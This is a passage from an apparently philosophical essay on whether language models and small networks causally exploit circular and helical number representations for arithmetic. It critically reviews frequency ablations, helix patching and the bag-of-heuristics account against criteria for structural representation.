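The improvement does not always occur. Chughtai and colleagues trained four transformers and four simpler networks without attention on addition modulo 113. Restricting the networks to their key frequencies raised the average loss from 2.67 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.021 for the transformers and from 1.63 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.007 for the simpler networks. These losses are still small, and a single poor network could dominate an average over four, but the results do not support a rule that concentrating the output on the key frequencies improves performance.

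Differences between networks also count against S as a measure of what drives success. Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They measured how concentrated an embedding's weight was across frequencies using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for an even spread and approaches 1 when a few frequencies dominate. Two of the dropout networks had coefficients of about 0.25 and losses below 10⁻⁸. A network trained without dropout on 40% of the questions had a coefficient of 0.76 and a loss of 1.98 × 10⁻⁷. The networks with less concentrated embeddings thus had lower losses, though they were also trained differently.

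### An illustration with seven numbers

A small calculation shows what it means to lose a frequency. It is an idealized example, not an experiment. Let a network add modulo 7 with frequencies 1 and 2, and let both have weight 1, so that the score of candidate c is

cos(2π(a + b − c)/7) + cos(4π(a + b − c)/7).

The correct candidate scores 2. Candidates one, two and three steps away score 0.40, −1.12 and −0.28. If we remove frequency 2 from the logits, the correct candidate scores 1 and the others score 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90. If we remove both frequencies, all seven candidates tie.

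| Frequencies left | Correct score minus best rival | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 100% |
| 1 only (or 2 only) | 0.38 | 1.18 | 100% |
| None | 0 | 1.95 | 1/7 (chance) |

The loss rises in two steps, but this only looks like the graded decline that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect, because one frequency already carries the whole structure of addition modulo 7. The other frequency repeats this structure in a different order around the circle, so it adds only margin. We can confirm this by multiplying the remaining frequency's scores by 3, which brings the loss back to 0.53 without adding any new relation among the numbers.

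The training runs offer some support for this view. Nanda and colleagues trained one network on 70% of the questions modulo 113, and it used only three key frequencies. Its loss was 9.85 × 10⁻⁸, lower than that of the main network, which used five, although the extra training data may have helped.

The margin matters more in a real network than in the idealized example. Modulo 113, neighbouring answers on any one circle are only 3.2° apart, so an error of more than 1.6° in the total angle selects the wrong answer. Modulo 7, the tolerance is almost 26°. Several imprecise circles can correct one another's errors, so a defender of the graded account could say that a set of circles resembles the numbers more reliably than any one of them does. That is a reasonable notion of similarity, but it has to be measured by how well the decoded angles add, not by counting frequencies.

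### Removing frequencies from a recurrent network's weights

Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, removed frequencies from the weights of a recurrent network instead of from the logits. A recurrent network reads its input one token at a time, updating a single internal state. This one added modulo 113, had a state of 256 numbers, and trained on 30% of the questions. It used the six frequencies 6, 15, 20, 29, 47 and 54.

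The network's output weight matrix can be broken down into simple components ordered by size. Twelve of these were enough for full accuracy, and they fell into six pairs, each dominated by one frequency. Deleting a pair therefore removes one frequency from the output weights for every later run.

Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Rangamani then removed the frequencies cumulatively, in the order 47, 29, 54, 6, 15, 20. Accuracy was still 100% after two removals, but fell to 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four and 6.2% after five. After all six were removed, it was 0.885%, exactly chance.

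Removing only one frequency and checking only accuracy might have suggested that none of the circles mattered. But when circles can compensate for one another, the network may use a circle even if removing it does not lower accuracy. The six removals together also give the fullest series of intermediate values for this kind of network, and success declines steadily across the series.

Accuracy falls as frequencies are removed, but it is less clear that structural similarity falls with it. After five removals the network still has one circle, which in the ideal case would be enough for 100% accuracy. Its accuracy is only 6.2%, which suggests that the angle the output weights read from this circle is too imprecise to pick out one of 113 answers. The removals therefore appear to measure how performance changes as the network loses redundancy. A better test of graded loss of similarity would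 be to shift the angles by small random amounts while keeping all six circles at full strength.

This edit is again on the output side of the vehicle. Rangamani found that it cannot be made as cleanly in the earlier layers, where components mix frequencies. For example, the largest component of the embedding contains both frequencies 47 and 29. Deleting everything related to one frequency removes it throughout the network, but also weakens other frequencies and lowers overall accuracy. Ablating a single embedded circle this way would therefore fail the isolation requirement.

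### Removing frequencies at the input

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes ablations on the input side of networks that add modulo 31, where there are 15 frequencies. The experimenters ranked the frequencies by their power in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed the strongest k. They compared the results with those for 20 random sets of k frequencies per network.

In every network and for every k from 2 to 14, keeping the k strongest frequencies preserved more accuracy than keeping k random ones, and removing them reduced accuracy more than removing k random ones. Networks trained in the standard way, by backpropagation, needed an average of 6.7 frequencies to recover 95% of their full accuracy. Networks trained with an alternative learning rule, DFC, needed an average of 9.3, well over half of those available.

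These ablations target the embedded circles more directly than edits to the logits do, and they include a comparison with random removals. But removing the strongest frequencies takes away more of the input signal than removing the same number at random, because the strongest frequencies have the most power by definition. A fairer control would remove equal amounts of power. The results show that the networks depend on information in these input frequencies, but they don't establish whether that information is the relations among the numbers or only what distinguishes one number from another.

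### Groups in which components carry different amounts of structure

In addition modulo a prime, every frequency carries the whole structure, so removing one cannot show the effect of losing only part of it. Chughtai and colleagues studied a group whose components differ in how much of the structure they carry. The group consists of the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and combining two means doing one after the other.

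The network has a single layer of MLP neurons and uses two homomorphisms from reorderings to matrices. The standard map gives each reordering its own 4 × 4 matrix, so it can identify the answer by itself. The sign map assigns +1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. It preserves how parities combine but cannot distinguish among the 60 reorderings of the same parity.

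| Removed | Loss when removed from the MLP activations | Loss when removed from the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.38 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sign map | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |
| Standard map | 7.55 | 7.23 |
| Both | not reported | 7.60 |

Guessing uniformly among 120 candidates would give a loss of 4.79. Removing the map that carries everything does severe harm, but the network loses little without the one that carries only parity. Parity still helps a little when nothing else is left, lowering the loss from 7.60 to 7.23. Perfect knowledge of parity would lower the loss of an otherwise uniform guess by ln 2, or 0.69.

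This is better evidence of graded dependence on structure than a count of frequencies, because the maps differ in how much of the group they preserve. But the standard map, which preserves more of the group, is also a much stronger signal. It accounts for 93% of the variance in the embeddings, while the sign map accounts for about 7%. An experimenter could separate the effects of structure and signal strength by scaling both maps to the same size before removing either.

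Other researchers have explained networks trained on the same task differently. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) proposes that the network sorts reorderings into cosets, the blocks formed by shifting a subgroup (a smaller group inside the whole) by a fixed element. The paper stresses that a proposed mechanism remains a theory until experiments test it causally, and it supports its own account with a series of interventions.

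*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) questions whether those interventions can show that a network uses cosets. It repeats them on 128 networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no nontrivial subgroups, so a network cannot be sorting its elements into useful cosets. The interventions nevertheless gave similar results. For example, swapping the embeddings of the left and right inputs destroyed performance in these networks, as it had in the earlier ones. The swap does this even though a + b equals b + a, because the networks learn separate embeddings for the two positions and the later weights fit only the original arrangement.

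Frequency ablation has the same problem. A fall in accuracy supports the hypothesis that the network exploits circles only to the extent that other hypotheses predict a different result. Removing five frequencies can distinguish this hypothesis from memorization, since a memorizing network would stay accurate, but it cannot distinguish Clock from Pizza, since both predict a fall.

### Two languages in one network

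Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, report the largest set of tests. They gave a one-layer transformer two artificial "languages", each with its own symbols for the numbers 0 to 112, and trained it on arithmetic modulo 113 in both. The simplest condition used only addition. Other conditions used subtraction, combined addition and subtraction, added a second copy of the addition task, or added the task of naming the larger of two numbers. They analysed 20 networks in each condition.

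For each language and task, they chose the five frequencies with the most energy in the MLP activations, considering only waves in a + b (or a − b for subtraction). They then tested the networks with only these components and the mean kept, and with only these components removed. In the addition-only networks, accuracy was 100% after keeping them and fell by 99.2 percentage points after removing them. Across all conditions, the average accuracy after keeping them was between 94.1% and 100%, and the average drop after removing them was between 98.7 and 99.6 points. The drop was at least 96.1 points in every network.

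These numbers show how consistent the effect is, but the tests intervene late in the computation. Like the logit ablations, they require the activations for all pairs of numbers. Where the map from neurons to logits is nearly linear, as in the original network of Nanda and colleagues, deleting a wave from the neurons is almost the same as deleting it from the logits. Removing the five frequencies makes accuracy collapse, which rules out memorized answers. The high accuracy after keeping them would not rule this out by itself, for the reason given earlier.

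Riemenschneider and Frank also removed an answer subspace, the eight directions along which the network's average activations vary most from one answer to another. They removed it at two points in the residual stream, just before the MLP and at the end. The average drops in accuracy for the addition-only networks were as follows.

| Directions removed | Before the MLP | At the end |
|---|---|---|
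| Answer subspace of the same language | 95.8 points | 99.2 points |
| Answer subspace of the other language | 92.8 points | 98.9 points |
| Answer subspace of a separately trained network | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Eight random directions | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

The controls in the last two rows show that removing an arbitrary set of eight directions does not cause the same damage. However, in networks that also learned to name the larger number, removing eight random directions at the end caused an average drop of 23.4 points. Without that comparison, a drop of the same size after a targeted ablation could be mistaken for evidence that the targeted directions were special.

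Removing two directions of the other language's subspace before the MLP lowered performance by 29.6 points, removing four lowered it by 60.1, and removing eight lowered it by 92.8. Riemenschneider and Frank warn against reading this as a graded relation between structure and performance, because removing a larger subspace simply removes more.

The row for the other language matters for the causal test because the two languages use nearly the same eight directions but place the numbers in different positions. The average cosine similarity between the vectors for corresponding answers was 0.015, where 1 would mean identical directions. When the experimenters read one language's answers with the other's output symbols, 1.1% were correct, compared with 0.9% by chance. Removing the subspace found from one arrangement of the numbers therefore destroys performance with a different arrangement. The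 ablation locates the space where the network holds its answers, and its effect does not depend on where each number lies within it.

Riemenschneider and Frank explain why addition does not determine which number goes at which position. If we replace every input x by kx + d and every answer x by kx + 2d, all modulo 113 and with k not zero, every correct addition remains correct. There are 113 × 112 = 12,656 such relabelings. The case k = 1, d = 1 is the rotation considered earlier, which moves the inputs by one step and the answers by two. All these mappings fit addition equally well, and deleting a frequency or a subspace does not distinguish between them. To test whether success depends on a particular mapping, the experimenter has to move the inputs without moving the answers to match.

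### How the evidence meets the five requirements

| Requirement | Closest result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Graded loss | Rangamani's cumulative removals; the sign and standard maps of Chughtai and colleagues | Partly met |
| Gain | Better accuracy in the partly trained network of Nanda and colleagues | Weak |
| Isolation | The controls of Riemenschneider and Frank | Partly met |
| Stability | None | Untested |
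| Relational dependence | Neurons limited to waves in a + b | Suggestive |

The evidence partly meets the test for graded loss, because success falls in stages, but the signal also weakens in each series. For gain, the edits that improve performance remove noise and leave the angles unchanged. The isolation controls show that the damage is specific to certain directions, but not that it is specific to the similarity, since removing those directions also removes the information that identifies the answer.

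Stability remains untested because none of these experimenters changed what the symbols stood for and then checked whether the damaged network outperformed the intact one. As for relational dependence, some neurons carry only waves in a + b, which indicates that the network treats pairs with the same sum alike. But no ablation here disturbed the relations among the numbers while keeping each number recognizable.

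Removing frequencies does not meet even the weak condition (M) that Gładziejewski and Miłkowski take from Woodward, because it does not change the similarity alone. Removing them from the logits leaves the embedded similarity unchanged, and removing them from the weights or activations changes both the similarity and the strength of the signal. The drop in accuracy is good evidence that these networks compute their answers from a few frequencies, but it is not enough to show that they succeed because the circles resemble the numbers.

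## Removing and replacing number structure in language models

Unlike a network trained only on modular addition, a language model learns from general text and uses its number activations for dates and prices as well as sums, so researchers must find the number structure among everything else in the activations before they can test it. Some have filtered frequencies out of a model's layers, much as in the small modular-addition networks. Others have fitted a curve to the activations and replaced the activations with points from the curve.

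### Filtering frequencies in GPT-2-XL

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters, on English addition questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". Both numbers were at most 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

The answers range from 0 to 520, so each attention module and each MLP contributes to the logits of 521 candidate answers. In the Fourier transform of these contributions, a wave with k cycles has a period of 520/k. The experimenters set the boundary between low and high frequencies at k = 50, a period of 10.4. The waves for parity, the remainder after division by 5 and the units digit are therefore high-frequency, while the waves that track rough size are low-frequency.

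Their filter replaces a module's output with the nearest vector that contributes nothing to the logits at the unwanted frequencies. They applied it to all the attention modules, all the MLPs, or both. The accuracies were as follows:

| Modules filtered | Low frequencies removed | High frequencies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLPs only | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

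The number of directions a filter deletes does not alone determine the damage. Removing the high-frequency waves from both kinds of module does less harm than removing the low-frequency ones, even though there are about four times as many of them. The low-frequency filter also deletes the same directions in both kinds of module, but it lowers accuracy by 64 percentage points in the MLPs and by less than one point in the attention modules. Part of this difference arises because the attention modules write little signal at low frequencies.

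The attention modules and MLPs also compensate for each other. Removing the high frequencies lowers accuracy by 21 points when only the attention modules lose them, by 2 points when only the MLPs do, and by 73 points when both do. Rangamani's recurrent network behaved similarly when it lost several frequencies.

The model's errors are more informative than its accuracy. With low frequencies removed from the MLPs, its answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the units digit was still right. With high frequencies removed from the attention modules, its errors were all smaller than 6, so the answers were still roughly the right size. General damage to the network would not produce two such different patterns. The results show that the model gets the units digit and the size from different parts of the spectrum, but not how it gets them, since a model that looked up units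 digits in a stored table would make the same mistakes.

The filter removes information about the answer from the modules' outputs and leaves the embeddings of 15 and 93 unchanged. In this respect it resembles the logit edits in the small networks, but it acts during a single run, and later layers receive the filtered values.

Another experiment changed the embeddings themselves. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small (124 million parameters) on addition from a random start, and it reached only 53.95% accuracy. They then gave the network embeddings from a pre-trained model, kept those fixed and trained the other layers from random starts. Accuracy rose to 100% in all five runs. Success increased when number structure was added, which meets the gain requirement. But pre-trained embeddings differ from random ones in many ways besides their periodic structure, and the other layers had a whole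 training run to adapt to them. The experiment therefore shows that the pre-trained embeddings make addition easier to learn, but not that the circles are the reason.

A further comparison suggests that addition does not require periodic structure. The larger GPT-2-XL, trained on the task from randomly initialized weights, showed no Fourier features in its embeddings or its layers' outputs, yet it answered 94.44% of the questions correctly. Its wrong answers were within 2 of the correct ones.

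### Fitting a helix and inserting it

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters and no special training in arithmetic. They gave each model all 10,000 problems of the form a + b, where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J solved 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models encode each of these numbers as a single token, so each number has one activation to study at each layer.

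The fit of the generalized helix proceeds in four steps.

1. Record the residual stream at the token for a, for every a from 0 to 99.
2. Reduce these vectors to 100 dimensions by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the data vary most.
3. Use linear regression to find the coefficients that best turn the nine functions in B(a) into the 100 coordinates.
4. Reverse the reduction, which gives the matrix C in the full width of the residual stream (4,096 for GPT-J).

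The experimenters then patched helix(a) into corrupted problems at the first number's token and averaged the logit difference over 100 pairs of problems that the model could solve. For comparison, they patched in the actual activation for a, its first nine principal components, a fit with the same circles but no linear term, and a polynomial fit with the powers a to a⁹.

The results for GPT-J on addition and five other tasks are below. Each entry is the largest logit difference that the method reached at any layer.

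| Task | Whole activation | Helix | Circles | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

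For addition, the helix produces 86% of the effect of the whole activation, and the polynomial produces 37%. The polynomial has as many terms as the helix, so extra freedom in the fit does not explain the difference. The helix also has a larger effect than nine principal components, even though it has only eight working functions, since the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number. Leaving out the linear term lowers the logit difference only from 7.21 to 6.83, so most of the effect comes from the circles.

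PCA is a strong baseline, but it picks the directions along which activations vary most, and a model may make little use of some of that variation. The helix does better, which suggests that its directions are closer to the ones that matter for addition.

The helix does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation x − a = 0. The equation is the most informative of these tests because the model only has to repeat a. If the helix captured everything the activations encode about a, it should do very well here, but it produces only 68% of the full effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that number activations may contain structure the helix leaves out, but they remain confident that the models use the helix for addition.

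The patch replaces everything at one token with a point on the helix. Its success shows that this point contains nearly all the information the later layers need to identify the number to add. But every number from 0 to 99 has its own point, so the later layers could be using the point either as a label or as a position in a structure.

### Held-out and shuffled numbers

A fit with nine functions to only 100 numbers could merely memorize where each number lies, so Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80% of the numbers and patched with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still did better than PCA. They also fitted a helix with the single period 100 to the numbers that do not end in 3, then looked at where the activations for 3, 13, 23 and so on fell. Each lay about where one would expect from its neighbours. For example, 93 lay between 89 and 95.

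The held-out test is better evidence for structural similarity than the original patch. The experimenter infers where a number should lie from the positions of other numbers and inserts that point, and the model responds as it would to the missing number. The relations among the activations therefore predict something about the model's behaviour. But the inferred point is close to the real one, so a model that matched each activation to the nearest learned position would also pass.

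In the other check, the experimenters put the numbers in random order before fitting. The resulting helix had no causal relevance, probably because it fitted the activations poorly. Eight functions fitted to 100 points in random order explain only about 8% of their variance on average, so the fitted points all lie near the average activation. Inserting one of them gives the model almost no information about which number to add.

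The shuffled fit answers the objection that a formula with nine terms could fit anything. It does not test whether addition depends on the order of the numbers inside the model, because shuffling changes only the experimenter's labels and leaves the model's activations intact. To test that, the experimenter would have to scramble the activations while keeping each number recognizable, then check which sums go wrong.

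### Removing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark also removed the helix directions from the residual stream at the number's token, one layer at a time, and left the rest of the activation in place. This did roughly as much damage as ablating the whole activation at that layer.

In GPT-J, this removes at most nine of 4,096 directions. The remaining directions are not enough on their own for addition, although they contain enough information to matter on other tasks. Together with the patching results, this is strong evidence that GPT-J gets the first number mainly from the few directions removed.

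However, the reported comparison is with removing everything rather than nine other directions. Nine random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would on average contain only about 0.2% of an evenly spread signal, so removing them would be too weak a control. Stronger controls would remove nine random directions from the region in which number activations vary, or the nine leading principal components. If these did as much damage, the result would show only that addition fails when the model loses most of what distinguishes one number from another.

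The difficulty from the modular networks would remain even with a perfect control, because the ablation removes each number's identity along with its place on the helix.

### From two helices to their sum

Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose that language models use the Clock algorithm. They trace it in GPT-J, where a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits.

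Further fitting and patching experiments support this. At some layers, a helix in a + b with nine functions models the last token better than 27 principal components do. About 1% of the MLP neurons (4,587) are enough to solve 80% of the problems when all the others are held at their average values. The experimenters described the input to each of these neurons by a formula with linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, using the same four periods as the helix. When they replaced the real inputs with the formulas, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

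Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the MLPs use the angle-addition identities to combine two angles into one, but they acknowledge that they could not isolate this step in the model, and that Nanda and colleagues had not isolated it either. The gap matters for the causal test because this is where the model would have to be sensitive to the relation that Shea's account requires. The experiments establish that GPT-J has helices for a and b early on and a helix for a + b later. But a model that computed the sum in some other way and then represented it in its usual number format would also have all three helices.

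They do offer a reason why a model would use circles. In GPT-J, a straight line fits the numbers from 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along this line gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of the problems with answers below 100, while GPT-J solves more than 80% of them. The fit still leaves a typical error of about 1.6 in each number's position, which is enough to make most sums wrong. An overall measure of fit can be close to its maximum even when the structure is much too imprecise for the task, which is another reason to measure similarity by whether the sums are correct.

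GPT-J's mistakes fit the circular account. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Numbers that differ by 10 coincide on the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 and are only 36° apart on the circle of period 100, so they are easy to confuse.

But a model that handled each digit separately would also make errors of 10 if it got the tens digit wrong. According to *Close enough?* (2026), Baeumel and colleagues found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that read a three-digit number as one token. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites Levy and Geva for the claim that each decimal position has its own group of neurons, which would explain why mistakes are typically in a single digit. The pattern of errors therefore doesn't favour the Clock algorithm over a digit-by-digit account.

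In Llama, patching in the helix for a works well, but patching in the helix for a + b at the last token is less effective than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the cause is Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two transformed copies of their input. They acknowledge that a model may combine the Clock algorithm with other methods.

### The bag of heuristics

*Addition in Four Movements* describes earlier researchers as divided over whether language models compute sums by an algorithm or match patterns. On the pattern-matching side, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, propose that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule that applies to some problems and slightly raises the logits of certain answers. No single rule solves a problem, but together the rules raise the logit of the right answer most.

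The experimenters studied all four arithmetic operations, mainly in Llama3-8B but also in Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. By patching one component at a time, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, are enough to do this. They then plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers and sorted the neurons into types.

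| Type of heuristic | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval, such as 150 to 180 |
| Modulo | A number or the result has a certain remainder, such as 2 after division by 5 |
| Pattern | A number or the result has certain digits, such as 5 in the tens place |
| Identical operands | The two numbers are equal |

Another type covers neurons that promote several unrelated results in division. The experimenters assigned a neuron to a type if that type's rule applied to at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. They classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation this way.

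They then ran two ablation experiments. In the first, they set all the neurons of one heuristic to zero and tested the model on problems it had solved when intact, 100 to which the rule applies and 100 to which it does not. Accuracy usually fell more on the problems covered by the rule, with an average drop of 29% from a starting accuracy of 95%. In the second, they removed the neurons of the heuristics that apply to a single problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that do not apply. They repeated the second experiment in Pythia at different stages of training, and removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage.

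These ablations are better controlled than the removal of the helix. They compare equal numbers of neurons, and the hypothesis predicts which problems the ablation should affect, not only that it will affect some. The moderate drop in the first experiment also fits a model that combines votes from many heuristics, since the remaining heuristics should still support the right answer.

Wrongly answered problems had more relevant neurons on average than correctly answered ones, the opposite of what we would expect if problems failed because too few rules applied to them. However, the relevant neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer when the model was wrong, which may explain the failures. Nikankin and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the types of heuristic themselves, so the categories may reflect what people find easy to recognize.

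The choice of problems may explain part of the disagreement with the Clock account. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and prompts without an instruction, and GPT-J solved 23% of the additions and Pythia 30%. The helix experiments used numbers below 100 and prompts with an instruction, which raised accuracy to around 80%. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a sharp break at 100 in GPT-J's number activations, so the model may represent three-digit numbers differently.

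### Whether periodic heuristics need the helix

Consider a neuron that is active when the first number leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. A neuron first forms a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream and then responds if the sum is high enough. If the residual stream contains the period-5 circle, the neuron can form the sum

cos(2π(a − 2)/5).

This equals 1 for 2, 7, 12 and so on, 0.31 for numbers one step away and −0.81 for the rest. With a cut-off anywhere between 0.31 and 1, the neuron responds to those first numbers and no others. It is therefore a detector in the sense used here, and its information comes from the circle.

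If an experimenter removes the circle, the sum is the same for every number, so the neuron is either always active or never active and no longer helps to choose an answer. Range heuristics would be impaired in a similar way, since they depend on the linear term or the circle of period 100 to tell large numbers from small ones. We should therefore expect the bag of heuristics to fail when the helix is removed. If so, the helix ablation cannot distinguish between the two accounts, because both predict failure.

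Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but call that a partial view, since many heuristics rely on these features and other kinds of features are involved too. Like Kantamneni and Tegmark, they find that the first layer is important for processing the numbers. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron there that responds to numbers ending in 8, and Kantamneni and Tegmark report that their helix patches are much more effective after this layer.

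The two descriptions can even apply to the same neuron. For example, a formula with waves of period 5 in a and b can describe the input to a neuron whose output makes it count as a modulo heuristic. The real disagreement is about neurons that respond to the result, such as when a + b lies between 240 and 270. The two numbers must be combined either before they reach such a neuron or in the neuron itself. Neither the Clock account nor the heuristics account shows in detail how this happens.

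Removing the helix and recording which heuristic neurons remain selective would test the connection directly, but neither paper describes such a test. The most interesting cases would be neurons that respond to remainders that do not match the helix's periods, such as a subtraction neuron that responds when the result is divisible by 8. Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 can separate even numbers from odd ones, but they cannot pick out the multiples of 8. If such neurons still worked without the helix, the model would have usable number structure elsewhere. If they failed, they would have to depend on the helix in some less direct way.

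The outcome also matters for what counts as exploitation. If the model uses a bag of heuristics, the circle is useful because it places numbers with the same remainder together. The model's success would then depend on a real relation among numbers. But the model would not need to add angles, so the similarity it exploited would be much simpler than the homomorphism in the Clock algorithm.

### Llama and Gemma compared

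The experiments on GPT-J start from a shape and test whether the model uses it. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) instead start by using distributed alignment search to find directions that control the answer, then test whether those directions are related to circles. They mainly study Gemma4-12B-it, using sums up to 99 and the corresponding subtractions, presented as text or as pictures.

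The causal subspace selected at layer 43 of 48, at the last token before the answer, had 22 dimensions. Swapping values in it produced the complete expected number in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the format and the operation.

They then fitted Fourier planes to the activations, one for each period, and ranked the directions of the causal subspace by their alignment with these planes. They swapped the most aligned directions first, then repeated the test starting with the least aligned. They did the same with a 16-dimensional causal subspace in Llama3.1-8B.

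| | Llama3.1-8B | Gemma4-12B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the 11 most Fourier-aligned directions | 84% | 23% |
| Effect of the remaining directions alone | little (5 directions) | 7% (11 directions) |
| Average squared cosine between the 11 directions and the Fourier planes | 13.1% | 2.6% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of the whole subspace's effect. The directions most related to circles produce most of that effect in Llama but not in Gemma, where neither half of the subspace has much effect without the other. Moving activations along the fitted circles also worked far better in Llama than in Gemma.

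In Gemma, the answers begin to form a ring ordered by their units digit at about layer 35, and the ring is clear by layer 38. At the same depth, a simple linear classifier becomes much better at reading the answer from the activations. Gemma therefore differs from the recurrent language models in *Convergent Evolution*, which developed strong periodic components although classifiers could not read remainders from them. However, changing the directions most related to the ring in Gemma usually fails to change the answer.

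The 84% and 23% figures need careful interpretation, though. A squared cosine of 13.1% corresponds to an angle of about 69°, so even in Llama the "Fourier-aligned" directions point mostly away from the Fourier planes. They align far more closely than random directions would, but most of what the experimenters swapped was not part of a circle. The 84% therefore measures the effect of swapping directions related to the circles, and swapping the circles alone might have less effect. Swaps in an optimized subspace can also mislead by acting through pathways that the model does not normally use.

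The figure for Gemma may understate the role of its circles. A swap counts as a success only if the model writes the whole new number. When only half of the subspace is swapped, the other half still encodes the old answer, so the model may write that answer even if the swapped half carries a lot of information about the new one. Swapping the two halves separately achieves 23% and 7%. The remaining 70% of the effect appears only when both are swapped together, and there is no principled way to divide it between them.

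The models also write numbers differently. Llama has a single token for every number up to 999, while Gemma writes one digit at a time. At the point where the experimenters intervened, Gemma was about to write only the first digit of its answer. Nine directions are linked to the choice of that digit. For addition in text, removing them from the causal subspace reduced the success rate of the swaps from 0.826 to 0.008, while removing nine random directions reduced it to 0.634. Some of the contrast between the two models may therefore come from how they write answers rather than how they represent numbers.

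This comparison also shows why ablations need controls of equal size. For addition in images, removing nine random directions lowered the success rate from 0.747 to 0.339, so untargeted removal eliminated more than half of the effect.

Gemma's causal subspace may still have structure even though the Fourier directions failed. Using only additions in text, Juan and colleagues fitted a single orthogonal map, which preserves lengths and angles, to carry each number's activation to that of the next number. The map found the next number in 65% to 70% of held-out cases, including in conditions it was not fitted on. A map that adds one from any starting number comes close to the homomorphism that makes circles useful. An orthogonal map consists of rotations in separate planes, possibly with reflections, so Gemma may have a circular arrangement that a search for fixed decimal periods does not detect.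 However, the experimenters tested only whether the map finds the right activation, not whether Gemma uses it to add.

### Necessity, sufficiency and differences between models

An ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not whether another network could do the same task differently. GPT-J cannot add without the directions that contain its helix. Yet the GPT-2-XL trained only on addition got most sums right with no detectable Fourier features, so a network can add reasonably well without circles.

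Sufficiency also depends on the task and the place in the network. In GPT-J, a point on the helix is nearly enough to specify which number to add, but not enough for several other tasks. In Gemma, the directions most related to circles are clearly not enough to set the answer. The two results concern different things, because the GPT-J patches changed a number in the question, while the Gemma swaps targeted the answer just before the model wrote it.

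The helix patch also matters for the gain requirement because it replaces GPT-J's irregular activation with a point on a perfectly regular helix. This raises structural similarity in one sense, but the effect on addition falls from 8.34 to 7.21, while the effect on a modulo 2 rises slightly, from 0.98 to 1.11. A defender of exploitation could reasonably reply that the addition result is weaker because the patch also deletes everything outside the helix. A cleaner experiment would move each number to its ideal point on the helix, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and test whether the model adds better.

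The closest result to a graded relation in language models comes from Štefánik and colleagues. *Close enough?* reports their finding that one can predict a model's arithmetic accuracy from how faithfully its representation of the answer follows a sinusoidal pattern. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect this association between similarity and success. But it is a correlation, and longer training might improve both the representation and the arithmetic without one causing the other. To satisfy condition (M), an experiment would have to change only the fidelity of the representation.

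The differences between models are consistent with the philosophical account, which ties exploitation to how a particular mechanism works. Two systems can contain similar circles and use them differently, and one may not use its circle at all. But these differences limit what any single experiment can establish. The helix results for GPT-J provide little evidence about the answer directions in Gemma, and a claim that language models in general exploit circular structure would require interventions in many more models.

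## Steering numbers along a circle, and circles that go unused

If a network uses a circle, removing the circle should cause mistakes, but phase steering should cause a specific wrong answer, the one that fits the new angle. A damaged network guessing among seven candidates would give that answer about one time in seven, so damage alone could hardly explain agreement with the predicted answers over many questions.

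### Turning the sum modulo 7

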